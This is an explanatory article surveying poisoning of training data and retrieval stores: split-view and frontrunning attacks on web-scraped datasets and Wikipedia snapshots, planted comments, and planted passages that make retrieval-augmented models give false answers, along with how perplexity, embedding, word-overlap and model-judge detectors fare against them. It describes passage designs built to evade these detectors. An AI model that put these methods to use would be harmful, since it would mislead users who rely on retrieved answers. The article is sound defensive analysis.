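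where t₀ is the start of the current run, t₀,prev is the start of the previous run, and tᵢ,prev is the time at which the previous run reached the article. If the program reached an article five hours into the last run, it should reach it about five hours into this one.

Wikipedia doesn't publish tᵢ,prev, but it publishes the time of every edit. Each article was copied after the last edit that appears in the old snapshot and before the first edit that doesn't. Edits to neighbouring articles narrow this interval further, because the program copied the articles in order. The estimates of past copying times were off by at most 27 minutes on average. Predictions for the next run were mostly within about 30 minutes of the estimates Carlini and colleagues made afterwards.

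An adversary's edit misses the snapshot if it comes after the program has copied the article, or so early that a volunteer undoes it first. Carlini and colleagues assumed the worst case for the adversary on both counts. For example, if they knew only that the program copied an article between 11:30 and 12:30, they counted an edit at 11:40 as a failure, because the copying might have happened at 11:30. They counted an edit at 11:20 as a success only if it would have survived the 70 minutes until 12:30. To estimate the chance of surviving that long, they searched 18 months of edit history for comments with words such as "revert" and measured the time since the preceding edit. About 32% of the reversals took more than an hour.

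Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but calculated from past records that 6.5% of edits would have entered the snapshot with the best choice of timing. They chose that timing with hindsight. Limits on how fast one user can edit, and bans on abusive users, would also stop anyone from altering 6.5% of Wikipedia. However, the calculation allowed only one attempt per article, and an adversary interested in a single article could try again at the next snapshot.

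Smaller Wikipedias were often more exposed. Carlini and colleagues repeated the calculation for 35 other languages, and 22 of them had a higher rate than English. The median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. A shorter run makes it easier to predict when the program will reach an article.

The reversal times come only from edits that somebody undid, which limits what they show about detection. If an edit changes a figure from 30 to 90 and no volunteer notices, it does not appear among the reversals, and it will be in the next snapshot and every later one. For an edit that looks legitimate, 6.5% is therefore probably too low, and the timing hardly matters. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this problem when they discuss delaying snapshots to give moderators time to work. The delay helps only if a moderator can recognise the edit as malicious, and an attacker may make changes that look valid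 to a human reviewer.

### A search for real attacks

An adversary could have bought expired domains for years before Carlini and colleagues described the attack, so they checked whether anyone had. They looked for domains whose images and owner had both changed since the dataset was released.

Carlini and colleagues had the original pictures for CC-3M. Among domains with more than ten pictures, one showed both signs. Its new owner was a speculator who answered every request for a picture with an advertisement. When they looked for any change in the files, not just visible ones, they found two more candidates. In both cases the registration had briefly lapsed but the owner was the same, and the site had only saved its pictures in a new format.

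For LAION-400M, Carlini and colleagues had only the embeddings of the original pictures. They compared these with the embeddings of pictures they downloaded in April and August 2022, and counted a picture as changed if the cosine similarity was below 0.99. By April, 175 million pictures had changed, and by August 183 million, about 45% of the dataset. Three-quarters of the domains had at least one changed picture. They examined a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and none appeared malicious.

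These measurements are reasonable evidence that nobody had attacked the two datasets on a large scale by 2022. They can't rule out a small attack, because Carlini and colleagues examined only a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains, and some ownership records were hidden. The comparison would also have missed a poisoned picture with nearly the same embedding as the original.

The search also shows why a change in the data is a poor sign of poisoning. If an adversary had spent the $60 and replaced 41,000 pictures in LAION-400M, only about one in 4,500 of the 183 million changed pictures would have been poisoned. Watching only for new changes would help, but the number of changed pictures still grew by eight million between April and August. Exact comparison would also flag many pictures. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million original pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and 1.8 million of those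 no longer matched the original file.

Also requiring a change of domain ownership reduced the candidates in CC-3M to a number that a person could check in an afternoon. The ownership information came from domain registration records, and inspecting the images would not have revealed it.

Web pages also change for innocent reasons, and a program can easily overestimate how often. In *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) fetched 7,293 pages in October 2026, most of them sources cited for claims that experts had checked. Web servers send the code 200 when a request succeeds, but about 21% of the pages returned with this code lacked the main content. They were bot checks, error messages, or empty frames that needed a browser to fill them in. Zhang used software to label the pages, and a closer review of a sample suggested that the labels somewhat overstated how many lacked the main content.

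Zhang then estimated silent drift, in which a cited address still works but its content has changed. The rate was 5.8%, but counting every HTTP 200 response as a real page raised the apparent rate to 21.9%. An organization that compared each new copy of its sources with the last one could therefore get nearly four times as many warnings as there were real changes, and most of the real changes would be harmless updates.

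### A store that crawls its sources again

Carlini and colleagues studied whether poison can get into a dataset, not how hard it is to recognise afterwards. They ran no detector on poisoned data and tested no retrieval system. Their two attacks still apply to a vector store that regularly fetches fresh copies of its sources.

Suppose the shop's help desk copies warranty terms from a manufacturer's website. An employee reads the site in January, finds it accurate, and approves it as a source. In June the manufacturer moves to a new address and lets the old domain lapse. A stranger registers it, restores the old pages, and changes a two-year warranty to five years. That night the crawler fetches the new version. The employee checked the site carefully and correctly in January, but never saw the changed text.

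The shop could inspect every page again at each crawl. This would close the gap between inspection and copying, but the detector would have to recognise one wrong number in an otherwise genuine page, and the limits from the previous section apply. A list of approved domains would not help, because the domain name hasn't changed.

Software developers have the same problem with inherited trust. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) gives the example of Maven Central, a public library of software components, which lets whoever controls a domain such as example.com publish under the matching name. Someone who registers the domain after it expires can release malicious versions of components that other programs have used for years. Programs that download these versions handle them as ordinary updates.

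An employee who opens the page in a browser may not see what the crawler saw, even at the same moment. A website can recognise automated visitors and send them a different page, which *A Whole New World* (2025) calls cloaking. Differences between visitors are also common without any deceit. Zhang requested the same addresses with a simple program and with a full browser. Of the pages that blocked the simple program, 43.5% returned a success code (200) to the browser. Among pages where the simple program's request succeeded and the browser received the main content, the program got nothing usable from 11.4%. A mismatch between what the employee and the crawler see is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

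Frontrunning carries over most directly to sources that users can edit, such as the shop's customer wiki. Suppose the crawler visits at 2 a.m. every night and a moderator undoes a false edit after an hour. The crawler has a one in 24 chance of picking up an edit made at a random time of day, but it is certain to pick up one made at 1:50 a.m. The false text is then on the wiki for one hour but in the store for 24, until the next crawl replaces it. This does less damage than a false edit in a Wikipedia snapshot, which nobody corrects, but a customer who asks about refunds during that day will get the wrong answer. An employee who checks the wiki in the morning will find nothing wrong with it.

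Commercial search assistants have a similar delay. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, put test pages with unique codes on their own servers and asked several services questions about them. They changed the pages and watched the server logs to tell whether an answer came from a fresh copy or a stored one. The services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reused a page fetched for one user to answer another, and largely ignored the website's instructions on how long to keep it. After a page changed, answers could reflect the old version for anywhere from 30 minutes to a day or more.

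For most pages, this only means that the answers are slightly out of date. But if the old version contained a false edit, the services could keep repeating it after the website had corrected it, and a user who followed the citation would find the corrected page. Chen and colleagues note that the answers do not show the age of the copy. They also found that xAI's service read only the first half-megabyte of a long page, so even an up-to-date copy may differ from what a person sees.

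### What the maintainers have changed

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about split-view poisoning before publishing. Six of the datasets now come with hashes of their pictures. These include CC-3M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B, LAION-400M's successor with more than five billion entries. Users can choose whether to check the hashes. According to Carlini and colleagues, LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional because many people would rather have an accurate model than a secure one, and checking also discards every picture that has changed for harmless reasons. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

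LAION (2024), the non-profit organisation behind the LAION datasets, confirms that it computed its hashes for LAION-5B in early 2023 because of the study. It used the hashes to keep new, unchecked pictures out of Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version released in August 2024. The addresses in that version come from web pages collected up to September 2022, so their domains have had more than four years to expire. People still use the lists. On one of LAION's download pages, the counter for the English part of one edition stood at about 12,100, and the list had not changed since July 2024. Anyone who skips the hash check is probably more exposed now than a downloader was in 2022.

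Wikipedia's snapshots have also changed, apparently for other reasons. The Wikimedia Foundation ended the mid-month run in January 2026 and began to publish files from a new export system, according to its *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). The new system draws on a table of current page versions that the foundation updates daily, according to its *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025). The foundation replaced the old system to guarantee a level of service, according to its *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*. None of these public engineering records mentions poisoning, or the random order and review period that Carlini and colleagues had recommended.

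The 6.5% estimate depended on an article's place in a day-long run, so it doesn't carry over to the new files, where the figure could be higher or lower. The old system still exists, and in the discussion of the January change, an engineer wrote that there was no plan to stop producing its widely used file of article texts.

### Comments on other people's pages

An adversary can also plant text by posting a comment, which requires no expired domain or good timing. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text planted this way would end up in training data. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In their own copies of these pages, they replaced the comments with short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, then processed the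 pages as a language model developer would.

The text survived conversion from web page to plain text in 71.9% of cases. Of the pages where it survived, 5.5% also passed the filters for spam, language and quality. Multiplying the three shares gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13% of all pages. This is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, a recent collection of training text. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, and some sites would have blocked automated comments, so the true figure may be lower.

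Hashes would not stop this attack. They ensure that a downloader gets the same file the maintainer saw, but the maintainer's copy already contains the planted comment.

The filters rejected 94.5% of the pages with planted text, and 92.8% when Graf and colleagues left the original comments in place. Used as a poison detector, the filters would therefore have a true-positive rate only 1.7 percentage points above their false-positive rate. Their designers built them to find good writing, so these results don't show how well a purpose-built detector would work. They do show that a developer can't count on ordinary quality control to single out planted comments for removal. The shop would have even less protection, because a help desk crawls a product forum to collect the comments.

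## Experiments that plant documents in a retrieval corpus

A false comment that a shop's crawler copies from a product forum has no effect until a customer's question retrieves it, and even then the model may answer from other passages. To measure how often planted text changes an answer, researchers build their own retrieval systems, add passages to the store and ask questions. These experiments also show whether text written to rank near the top and change the answer looks unusual as a result.

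### Two conditions

Zou and colleagues split the attacker's task into two conditions. The retrieval condition requires the passage to rank among the top-k for the chosen question. The generation condition requires a model that reads only that passage to give the attacker's answer. They reason that a passage that produces this answer by itself will probably still produce it when the model also reads other passages.

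The researchers tested the attack on three public collections. Natural Questions has questions that people typed into Google and 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia. HotpotQA has questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article and 5,233,329 passages. MS-MARCO has questions from the search engine Bing and 8,841,823 passages from web documents. From each collection, the researchers drew 100 questions with short factual answers, chose a wrong answer for each, and added five passages to support it. The system retrieved five passages per question. The simulated attacker could not read the store or use the system's language model and, in the version described here, could not access the retriever either.

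Someone inspecting one of these passages would find the target question followed by a few fluent sentences containing the false answer. For the question of who runs OpenAI, the sentences describe Tim Cook moving there from Apple in 2024. They contain no instructions to the model and no garbled text.

With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the attack succeeded on 97% of the Natural Questions sample, 99% of the HotpotQA sample and 91% of the MS-MARCO sample. Across all eight models and three collections, success ranged from 88% to 99%. In a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages, it was still between 94% and 100%. A larger store offered little protection because a planted passage only has to outrank the passages closest to the question.

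Zou and colleagues also asked 1,000 questions from Natural Questions that the planted passages did not target. The system retrieved a planted passage for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. An employee who tested the help desk with a random sample of questions would therefore probably find nothing wrong.

To test whether an attacker must meet both conditions, they compared their passages with five other kinds of planted text. Each cell below shows the percentage of the five retrieved passages that were planted, followed by the attack success rate in percent.

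| What the planted passage contains | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100 / 3 | 100 / 6 | 100 / 2 |
| Meaningless characters tuned for retrieval | 99 / 1 | 100 / 1 | 97 / 3 |
| Text tuned only to force the false answer | 0 / 2 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 2 |
| An open instruction that includes the question | 73 / 62 | 99 / 93 | 75 / 71 |
| The false statement alone | 48 / 69 | 99 / 100 | 36 / 57 |
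| The question and the false statement | 96 / 97 | 100 / 99 | 89 / 91 |

The first three kinds meet at most one condition and almost never worked. The false statement alone did much better, because a statement on the right topic often ranks high on its own. On HotpotQA it filled nearly every retrieved place and succeeded every time. HotpotQA questions tend to name several people or works, so a statement that answers one probably repeats enough of these names to rank near the top. This success matters for detection because a plain false statement contains no copied question for an inspector to find.

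Retrieving more passages dilutes the poisoned ones but doesn't remove their effect. When Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 passages instead of five, planted passages made up only about a tenth of what the model read, yet the attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions.

### The copied question and the tight cluster

Copying the question into each passage leaves two traces. Part of each passage nearly matches what the user typed, and passages planted for the same question have similar embeddings because they share that text.

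In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how well poisoned passages can be detected by the first trace, text copied from the user's question. Their check compares each retrieved passage with the question, character by character, and discards the passage if any stretch of it is more than 80% similar. They tried it with three open-weight models on the same three collections. With the check in place, the attack by Zou and colleagues and two others that copy the question succeeded less than 12% of the time for every combination of model and collection. When there was no attack, the check changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and lowered it by 2.5 to 3.3 points on MS-MARCO.

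This defence is easy to apply and effective against these attacks, but at a help desk it might mistake more genuine passages for planted ones. Many shops have a list of frequently asked questions, and a genuine entry headed "How long do I have to send something back?" would match a customer's question as well as a planted passage does. The check also needs the customer's question, so it can run only when the system is answering. Someone inspecting the vector store in advance couldn't identify a planted passage by its opening question, because every entry in such a list opens with one.

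The second trace is harder for an attacker to avoid completely. Jung and colleagues prove that passages close to a question must also be fairly close to one another. Let q be the embedding of the question, x₁ to xₙ those of the planted passages, and c their average. Then

(1/n) Σ |xⱼ − q|² = (1/n) Σ |xⱼ − c|² + |c − q|².

The average squared distance of the passages' embeddings xⱼ from their own centre c is never more than their average squared distance from the question's embedding q. To prove this, we write each xⱼ − q as (xⱼ − c) + (c − q), expand the square and average over the passages. The cross terms cancel because the differences from an average add up to zero, and the remaining term, the squared distance between c and q, can't be negative. For example, if five passages with embeddings of length 1 each have a cosine of 0.9 with the question, the average cosine between pairs of them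 is at least 0.75.

A detector could look for this closeness, but the formula applies to any set of passages, so five genuine passages that rank equally high for the refund question are subject to the same limit. Only closeness beyond what retrieval requires is suspicious. The passages in the early attacks were much closer than required because they all contained the same sentence.

### Passages without a copied question

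Jung and colleagues then built an attack, published in August 2026, that leaves out the question and spreads the embeddings further apart. An inspector would see a two-part passage. The first part is roughly on topic but contains words that don't belong, and the second is fluent and leads to the false answer.

They planted ten such passages for each question and tested 1,000 questions from each collection, with five passages retrieved per question. On HotpotQA, the attack's success rate averaged over seven defences was 61.80% against GPT-5.4-mini and 55.09% against Claude Haiku 4.5. The passages of Zou and colleagues averaged 44.84% and 42.59%. The difference was largest for the check that looks for a copied question. Against that check, the new attack succeeded 75.5% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini and 72.2% with Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 9.2% and 1.9% for the older attack. The most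 effective defence was TrustRAG, which removes tight clusters and passages that conflict with the model's own knowledge. It reduced the new attack's success rate to 23.9% and 8.3%.

The attack did best on HotpotQA, however. With the three open-weight models, it averaged 61% to 63% on HotpotQA but only 32% to 35% on Natural Questions and 25% to 26% on MS-MARCO. On those last two collections the older attack averaged more, at 42% to 46%, even though the check for a copied question stopped most of it. A copied question helps a passage to rank, but an adversary would leave it out if the shop was likely to run the check.

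The out-of-place words are a new trace. In one sample, a passage about a rock musician's early recordings mentions Skype and Snapchat. A person who read it would probably notice, but the attack still succeeded 76% of the time on HotpotQA against a filter on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. The experiment therefore shows that an effective passage needs neither a copied question nor a tight cluster, but not that one passage can avoid every trace at once. The odd words are meant to defeat defences that look for clusters, so an adversary could omit them against a system without such a defence. The plain false statements in the experiment by Zou and colleagues had no odd words and no copied question, and they always worked on HotpotQA.

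### Attacks with a single passage

A detector that looks for clusters needs at least two planted passages to find one. Several recent attacks plant only one passage per question.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe an attack called CorruptRAG in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Its passage contains the question and a short note that presents the true answer as outdated and the false one as confirmed by the latest data. On the same three collections, with four GPT models, the attack succeeded on 84% to 98% of the questions, compared with 52% to 83% for a single passage of the kind used by Zou and colleagues.

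In a sample of 50 questions from Natural Questions, most had fewer than three relevant passages among the five retrieved, so true passages often outnumbered a single false one only slightly or not at all. When Zhang and colleagues added correct passages, the success rate of the older passage fell from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG still succeeded about 80% of the time. CorruptRAG's passage includes the claim that the others are out of date, which also explains why the added passages disagree with it.

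A language model asked to pick out the poisoned text caught 95% of the passages with overt instructions but only 10% of CorruptRAG's. In the CorruptRAG test, it also wrongly flagged 20% of the clean text, so it was more likely to flag clean text than poisoned text.

In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) tested a passage of at most 100 words that presents the true answer as a common misconception and gives a reason for the supposed mistake. For example, the fourth season of the television series *Chicago Fire* has 23 episodes, but their passage gives 24 and attributes the lower figure to older summaries that counted a two-part finale as one episode. The attack's success rate ranged from 31% to 94% across eight models and the three collections. *DenialRAG* also compares the attack with four other kinds of single passage, using only questions that the system had answered correctly before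 the attack. The table shows success rates (%) on HotpotQA for six of the models.

| What the planted passage contains | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answer only | 73 | 55 | 44 | 66 | 46 | 46 |
| False answer with invented citations | 86 | 78 | 67 | 72 | 47 | 49 |
| Open instruction | 57 | 92 | 59 | 99 | 57 | 35 |
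| True answer "outdated" | 85 | 74 | 57 | 91 | 91 | 49 |
| True answer "a misconception" | 94 | 89 | 61 | 77 | 44 | 49 |

The most effective kind of passage differed between models. GPT-5.2 gave the false answer more often than the older GPT-4o for all five kinds. An inspector would have to learn to recognise all five, which look quite different from each other.

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a longer passage that tells a story. It begins with the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and ends with institutions that supposedly endorse the new answer. The attack succeeded on 61% to 91% of the questions with four small models. These figures are weak evidence about rare poison, because Lu and colleagues used small samples of the collections. For Natural Questions, the store held 100 planted passages and only 115 to 127 clean ones, so nearly half of the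 passages were poisoned. Lu and colleagues state that the results do not measure retrieval from the full collections.

These passages resemble genuine corrections. Suppose the shop really had extended its refund period from 30 to 90 days. A careful employee would write that the limit is now 90 days and that some older pages still give 30. An adversary's passage could contain the same words, so a detector that flagged every such text would also flag the most up-to-date pages in the vector store.

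Statistics over the whole store are even less useful when only one passage is planted. For the shop's million passages, nε² falls from 0.000025 to 0.000001. The same detector could then be at most about half a percentage point more likely to raise an alarm for a poisoned store than for a clean one, compared with 2.4 points for five passages.

Single-passage attacks can still leave other traces. CorruptRAG and the attack by Zhurekbay and colleagues both copy the question into the passage, and Jung and colleagues' check reduced CorruptRAG's success to below 10%. Jung and colleagues' own attack avoids copying the question but uses ten passages. Lu and colleagues ran the closest test of a single passage without a copied question, as their worked example doesn't repeat the question. Their side experiment with HotpotQA used up to 100,000 clean passages, far fewer than the shop has.

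### A passage that misleads only in company

All the attacks so far use passages that are meant to mislead by themselves. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, October 2026) introduced a different test, called a split-knowledge probe. The planted passage leads to the false answer only if the model combines it with a genuine passage from the store.

Dahal and Xiong divide the retrieved passages into the genuine evidence A, the planted passages B, and the remaining passages H. The model answers the same question with four sets of these passages. They call a case strict if the false answer appears when the model reads all three groups but disappears when they leave out A, B or both.

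For example, suppose the shop gives members of its Gold scheme 90 days to return goods and other customers 30. A genuine passage states the 90-day rule. An adversary plants the sentence "Every customer with an online account is a member of the Gold scheme." A customer who is not a Gold member then asks, "I have an online account. How long do I have to send something back?"

| Passages the model reads | Answer |
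|---|---|
| Gold rule, planted sentence, other passages | 90 days |
| Gold rule, other passages | 30 days |
| Planted sentence, other passages | 30 days |
| Other passages only | 30 days |

This is the hardest case for per-document inspection because no single document is harmful on its own. The planted sentence doesn't mention refunds, so it wouldn't appear in a list of all the passages that give a refund period. Giving a model only the suspect sentence and asking the customer's question can expose a passage that meets the generation condition, but that test would fail here because the model would not answer "90 days".

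A more accurate detector would not solve this problem if it still checked one document at a time. Two stores could both contain the planted sentence while only one also contains the Gold rule. The sentence would lead to a wrong refund answer only in the store with the rule. The detector must return the same result for the sentence in both stores, so it can't identify which one will give customers the wrong refund period. The shop could also inspect the sentence while it has no such effect, then create the problem by adding the Gold rule a month later.

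Removing passages one at a time doesn't identify the planted one either. In a strict case, the false answer disappears whether the shop removes the planted sentence or the genuine Gold rule. An employee could narrow the search to those two but wouldn't know which to delete.

Anyone who compared the planted sentence with the scheme's membership terms would see that it is false, but an employee investigating refunds has little reason to check who belongs to the Gold scheme. The attack is also harder to carry out, because the adversary has to know or guess that the Gold rule is in the store and needs the retriever to return both passages together. The attacker in the experiments by Zou and colleagues needed no such knowledge. Dahal and Xiong ran their probe on HotpotQA, whose questions are designed to need more than one fact. Many customers ask questions that a single passage can answer, and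 these give an adversary fewer chances to use this attack.

### How the tests differ from a working help desk

All these experiments start with the planted passages already in the store, so a 97% success rate is the chance that an attack works once its passage has got in. Lu and colleagues explicitly leave open whether any particular system would give an attacker that access. If one attempt in ten got past the shop's intake, the same attack would change the answer in 9.7% of attempts. The attacker could try again, but each attempt might attract attention.

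The questions in these experiments are short and factual because researchers need answers they can score. Zou and colleagues chose questions with one specific answer for this reason, and Jung and colleagues left out the MS-MARCO questions that ask for a description. A help desk also gets questions such as which of two vacuum cleaners suits a home with pets. A planted passage could bias the answer without making any single statement in it wrong, and these success rates don't measure that.

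Scoring is imperfect even for short answers. Zou and colleagues, like Zhurekbay and colleagues, count an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the output, so a model that mentions the false answer only to reject it counts as fooled. Dahal and Xiong examine this problem in detail. When Zou and colleagues read the answers themselves, the success rate for GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%, so the error in that test was small.

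The attacker also knows the question in advance, but the wording does not have to match exactly. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the questions after planting the passages, the attack still succeeded on 87% of the Natural Questions sample, 93% of the HotpotQA sample and 79% of the MS-MARCO sample. An attacker who wants to change the shop's refund period can easily guess that customers will ask about it, but would find it harder to prepare for an unusual question.

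The tests may understate the danger because most of the questions concern public facts, which a model may remember from training. That knowledge can help it resist a false passage. According to Jung and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B answered 37% of the HotpotQA questions correctly without any retrieved passages. A model is much less likely to have learned one shop's current refund period, so it has little besides the retrieved text to rely on.

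## Experiments with detectors that judge each document alone

Several detectors have caught more than 95% of the planted passages in their designers' tests. If poisoned text were nearly the same as clean text, the total variation bound would make such results impossible without many false alarms. The planted passages must therefore have differed from the clean ones in some way that the detectors could measure. The results apply to the shop's help desk only if an adversary has to leave that difference in the text.

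### Improbable wording

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The model reads one token at a time and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. If these probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n).

A text of four tokens with probabilities ½, ¼, ¼ and ½ has a perplexity of 64^(1/4), or about 2.8. Replacing one of the middle tokens with an odd word with probability 1/1,000 raises the perplexity to about 11.

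A perplexity filter flags passages whose perplexity exceeds a threshold, on the assumption that poison is badly written, but the shop's false refund rule is well written. If the model gives "90" half the probability of "30" at that point in the sentence, halving that one probability raises the perplexity of a 100-token passage by only 0.7%.

Zou and colleagues tried to find their own planted passages this way. Any threshold that caught a large share of them also flagged a large share of the clean text. They suggest this is because GPT-4 wrote most of each passage and the copied question is ordinary English. It is unclear how they got their figures, because the tool they name for the calculation, cl100k_base, is a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens but doesn't assign probabilities.

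Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, repeated the test with GPT-2, an early language model. They set the perplexity threshold so that about 1% of clean passages would exceed it. The planted Natural Questions passages tended to have higher perplexity than the clean ones, with an AUROC of 77% with the copied question and 73% without it, but none exceeded the threshold in either case.

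Clean text varies so much that a moderately odd passage doesn't stand out. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) compared clean Natural Questions passages with passages planted by an attack called DEJA. The clean passages had an average perplexity of 29.0 and a standard deviation of 101.1, while the planted ones averaged 12.2 with a standard deviation of 2.1. In a collection of financial texts, the planted passages were also more fluent than the clean ones. A defender could flag unusually low perplexity instead, but would then reject the most clearly written genuine passages. The shop's store probably varies at least as much, since it holds part numbers, error codes and hastily typed support tickets.

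A single clean document with unusually high perplexity can also make the threshold too high to be useful. To avoid false alarms on HotpotQA, Jung and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity among the clean passages their system retrieved. The logarithm of that value was 9.93, which is a perplexity of about 20,500 if the logarithm is natural. All four attacks they tested against this filter still succeeded more than 60% of the time.

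*Someone Hid It* (2026) examined an attack that alters existing documents in collections of about 50,000. The changes raised the documents' perplexity, but most altered documents still scored below the 100 highest in the original collection, so deleting the top 100 would miss most of them. Deleting the same proportion of the shop's store would remove 2,000 passages.

### Distance from known clean passages

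Another approach examines a passage's embedding instead of its wording. *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (Xian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies attacks on medical question answering. Each planted passage is a question followed by whatever the attacker wants to insert, such as a false diagnosis or a person's contact details.

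They found that adding unrelated text to a question moves its embedding roughly at a right angle to its original direction, so the resulting passage still scores high for the question. Clean passages are usually further away. With the Contriever retriever, the angle between a question and the clean passages retrieved for it averaged about 70 degrees. The planted passages therefore lie in a part of the embedding space where clean ones are rare.

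To find them, the defender collects an anchor set of clean passages for the questions that need protection. The detector computes the average μ of their embeddings and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the embeddings vary in each direction. The score of a new embedding x is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the average:

s(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

This measures distance in units of normal variation. Suppose the anchor embeddings have a standard deviation of 0.30 in one direction and 0.02 in another. A passage 0.30 from the average in the first direction scores (0.30/0.30)², or 1. A passage only 0.10 from the average in the second direction scores (0.10/0.02)², or 25, because clean passages are rarely that far from the average in that direction.

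Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and an estimate of their covariance from a limited number of anchors can be too unstable to invert. Xian and colleagues therefore use

Σ = (1 − β)S + β(tr(S)/d)I,

where S is the covariance measured on the anchors, d is the number of dimensions, tr(S)/d is the average variance per dimension, and I is the identity matrix. A larger β, which lies between 0 and 1, pulls every direction's variance closer to the average. This makes the estimate more stable but discards some information about how the clean embeddings vary.

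The detector flags any passage that scores above the 95th percentile of the anchors' scores. It caught more than 98% of the planted passages across 225 combinations of medical collection, retriever, question set and inserted text. It also caught more than 95% of passages made with the method of Zou and colleagues. A simpler detector, which used only the length of the embedding vector, caught fewer than half of the passages planted in the medical collections, except with Contriever. That retriever gives longer texts longer vectors, and the simpler detector caught more than 95% of the passages there.

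These rates are high, but much of the inserted text had little to do with the question. One kind of test passage put a medical question next to a few sentences about the clothes worn on a Dutch holiday. By contrast, the shop's false refund rule differs from the true one by a single number. Its embedding would be close to that of the true rule, which belongs in the anchor set, so the detector would be unlikely to flag it.

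Kumar and Sahaym tested a related detector, DRS, which looks for unusual shifts in directions where clean embeddings hardly vary. Across four collections, it missed 70% to 85% of the passages from the attack by Zou and colleagues. On Natural Questions, it flagged 14.6% of the planted passages and 15.4% of the clean ones, so it was no better than guessing. This shows that the general idea can fail on a well-known attack, but it doesn't refute the results of Xian and colleagues, whose detector uses a different formula.

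Their first attempt to run DRS also shows that such methods need a lot of clean data. They calibrated it on 199 clean passages with 384-dimensional embeddings, and it flagged 94.5% of the clean medical passages instead of the intended 1%. With a larger calibration set and a corrected way of setting the threshold, it flagged 3.5%.

### Word overlap and trained filters

In *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025) expect a planted passage to be dense with words related to the question and the false answer, because it has to meet both the retrieval and generation conditions.

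FilterRAG is a filter that runs when someone asks a question. For each retrieved passage, a small language model answers the question from that passage. FilterRAG counts the words in the passage that match a word in the question or in this answer, including repetitions, and divides this count by the number of different words in the passage. By default, it removes passages that score 0.2 or more.

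We can try this on the question "How long do I have to send something back?", counting only exact matches.

| Passage | Small model's answer | Matching words | Different words | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How long do I have to send something back? You have 90 days to send something back." | 90 days | 16 | 12 | 1.33 |
| "Customers may return an item for a full refund within 90 days of delivery." | 90 days | 2 | 14 | 0.14 |
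| "Customers may return an item for a full refund within 30 days of delivery." | 30 days | 2 | 14 | 0.14 |

FilterRAG would remove the first passage and keep the other two. The real filter also counts words with similar meanings, which might raise the scores of the last two passages, but by about the same amount. A genuine FAQ entry could score as high as the first passage.

A second version, ML-FilterRAG, combines this density with the number of matching words, the passage's perplexity and the probability of the small model's answer. A classifier trained on labelled clean and poisoned passages then uses these features to classify each passage as clean or poisoned.

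Edemacu and colleagues tested both filters on the three collections that Zou and colleagues used. With GPT-4 writing the final answers, the attack succeeded on 82% to 90% of the questions without a filter and on 3% to 9% with either filter. The attacker's answer appeared in 2% to 9% of responses even when the store was clean, so the filters removed nearly all the attack's effect. Compared with a clean store, FilterRAG lowered accuracy by one to four percentage points, and ML-FilterRAG lowered it by up to about two.

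On MS-MARCO, lowering the filter's threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 reduced the share of poison in the text given to GPT-4 from 6.5% to 0.5%, but accuracy fell from 84% to 62% because the filter also removed more clean passages. Raising the threshold to 0.3 increased the poisoned share to 23%. Someone who knows which passages are poisoned can try several thresholds and pick the best, but the shop doesn't know which ones are.

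Edemacu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the filters only against the attack by Zou and colleagues. That attack copies questions into its poisoned passages, which creates the overlap that FilterRAG measures. Edemacu's team also trained ML-FilterRAG on passages from this attack and close imitations of them.

### A language model as judge

A language model can also be used to classify passages as clean or poisoned. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o mini on a mixture of clean and poisoned biomedical documents. The poisoned ones were genuine documents rewritten around a false claim, without knowledge of what users would ask.

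GPT-4o mini flagged every document from two attacks that produce garbled text, but only 27.6% of the documents with open instructions, 2.6% of those from the new attack and 1.1% of those from Zou and colleagues' method. In the earlier test of CorruptRAG, a model caught 95% of the passages with open instructions, so the detection rate depends heavily on the test even for this more easily detected poison.

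GPT-4o mini raised no false alarms, but the test appears to have included about 1,000 clean documents, so we can be 95% confident only that its false-positive rate is below about 0.3%. That would still allow up to 3,000 false alarms in the shop's store. The model's true-positive rate was 1.1%, so it would most likely miss all five planted passages.

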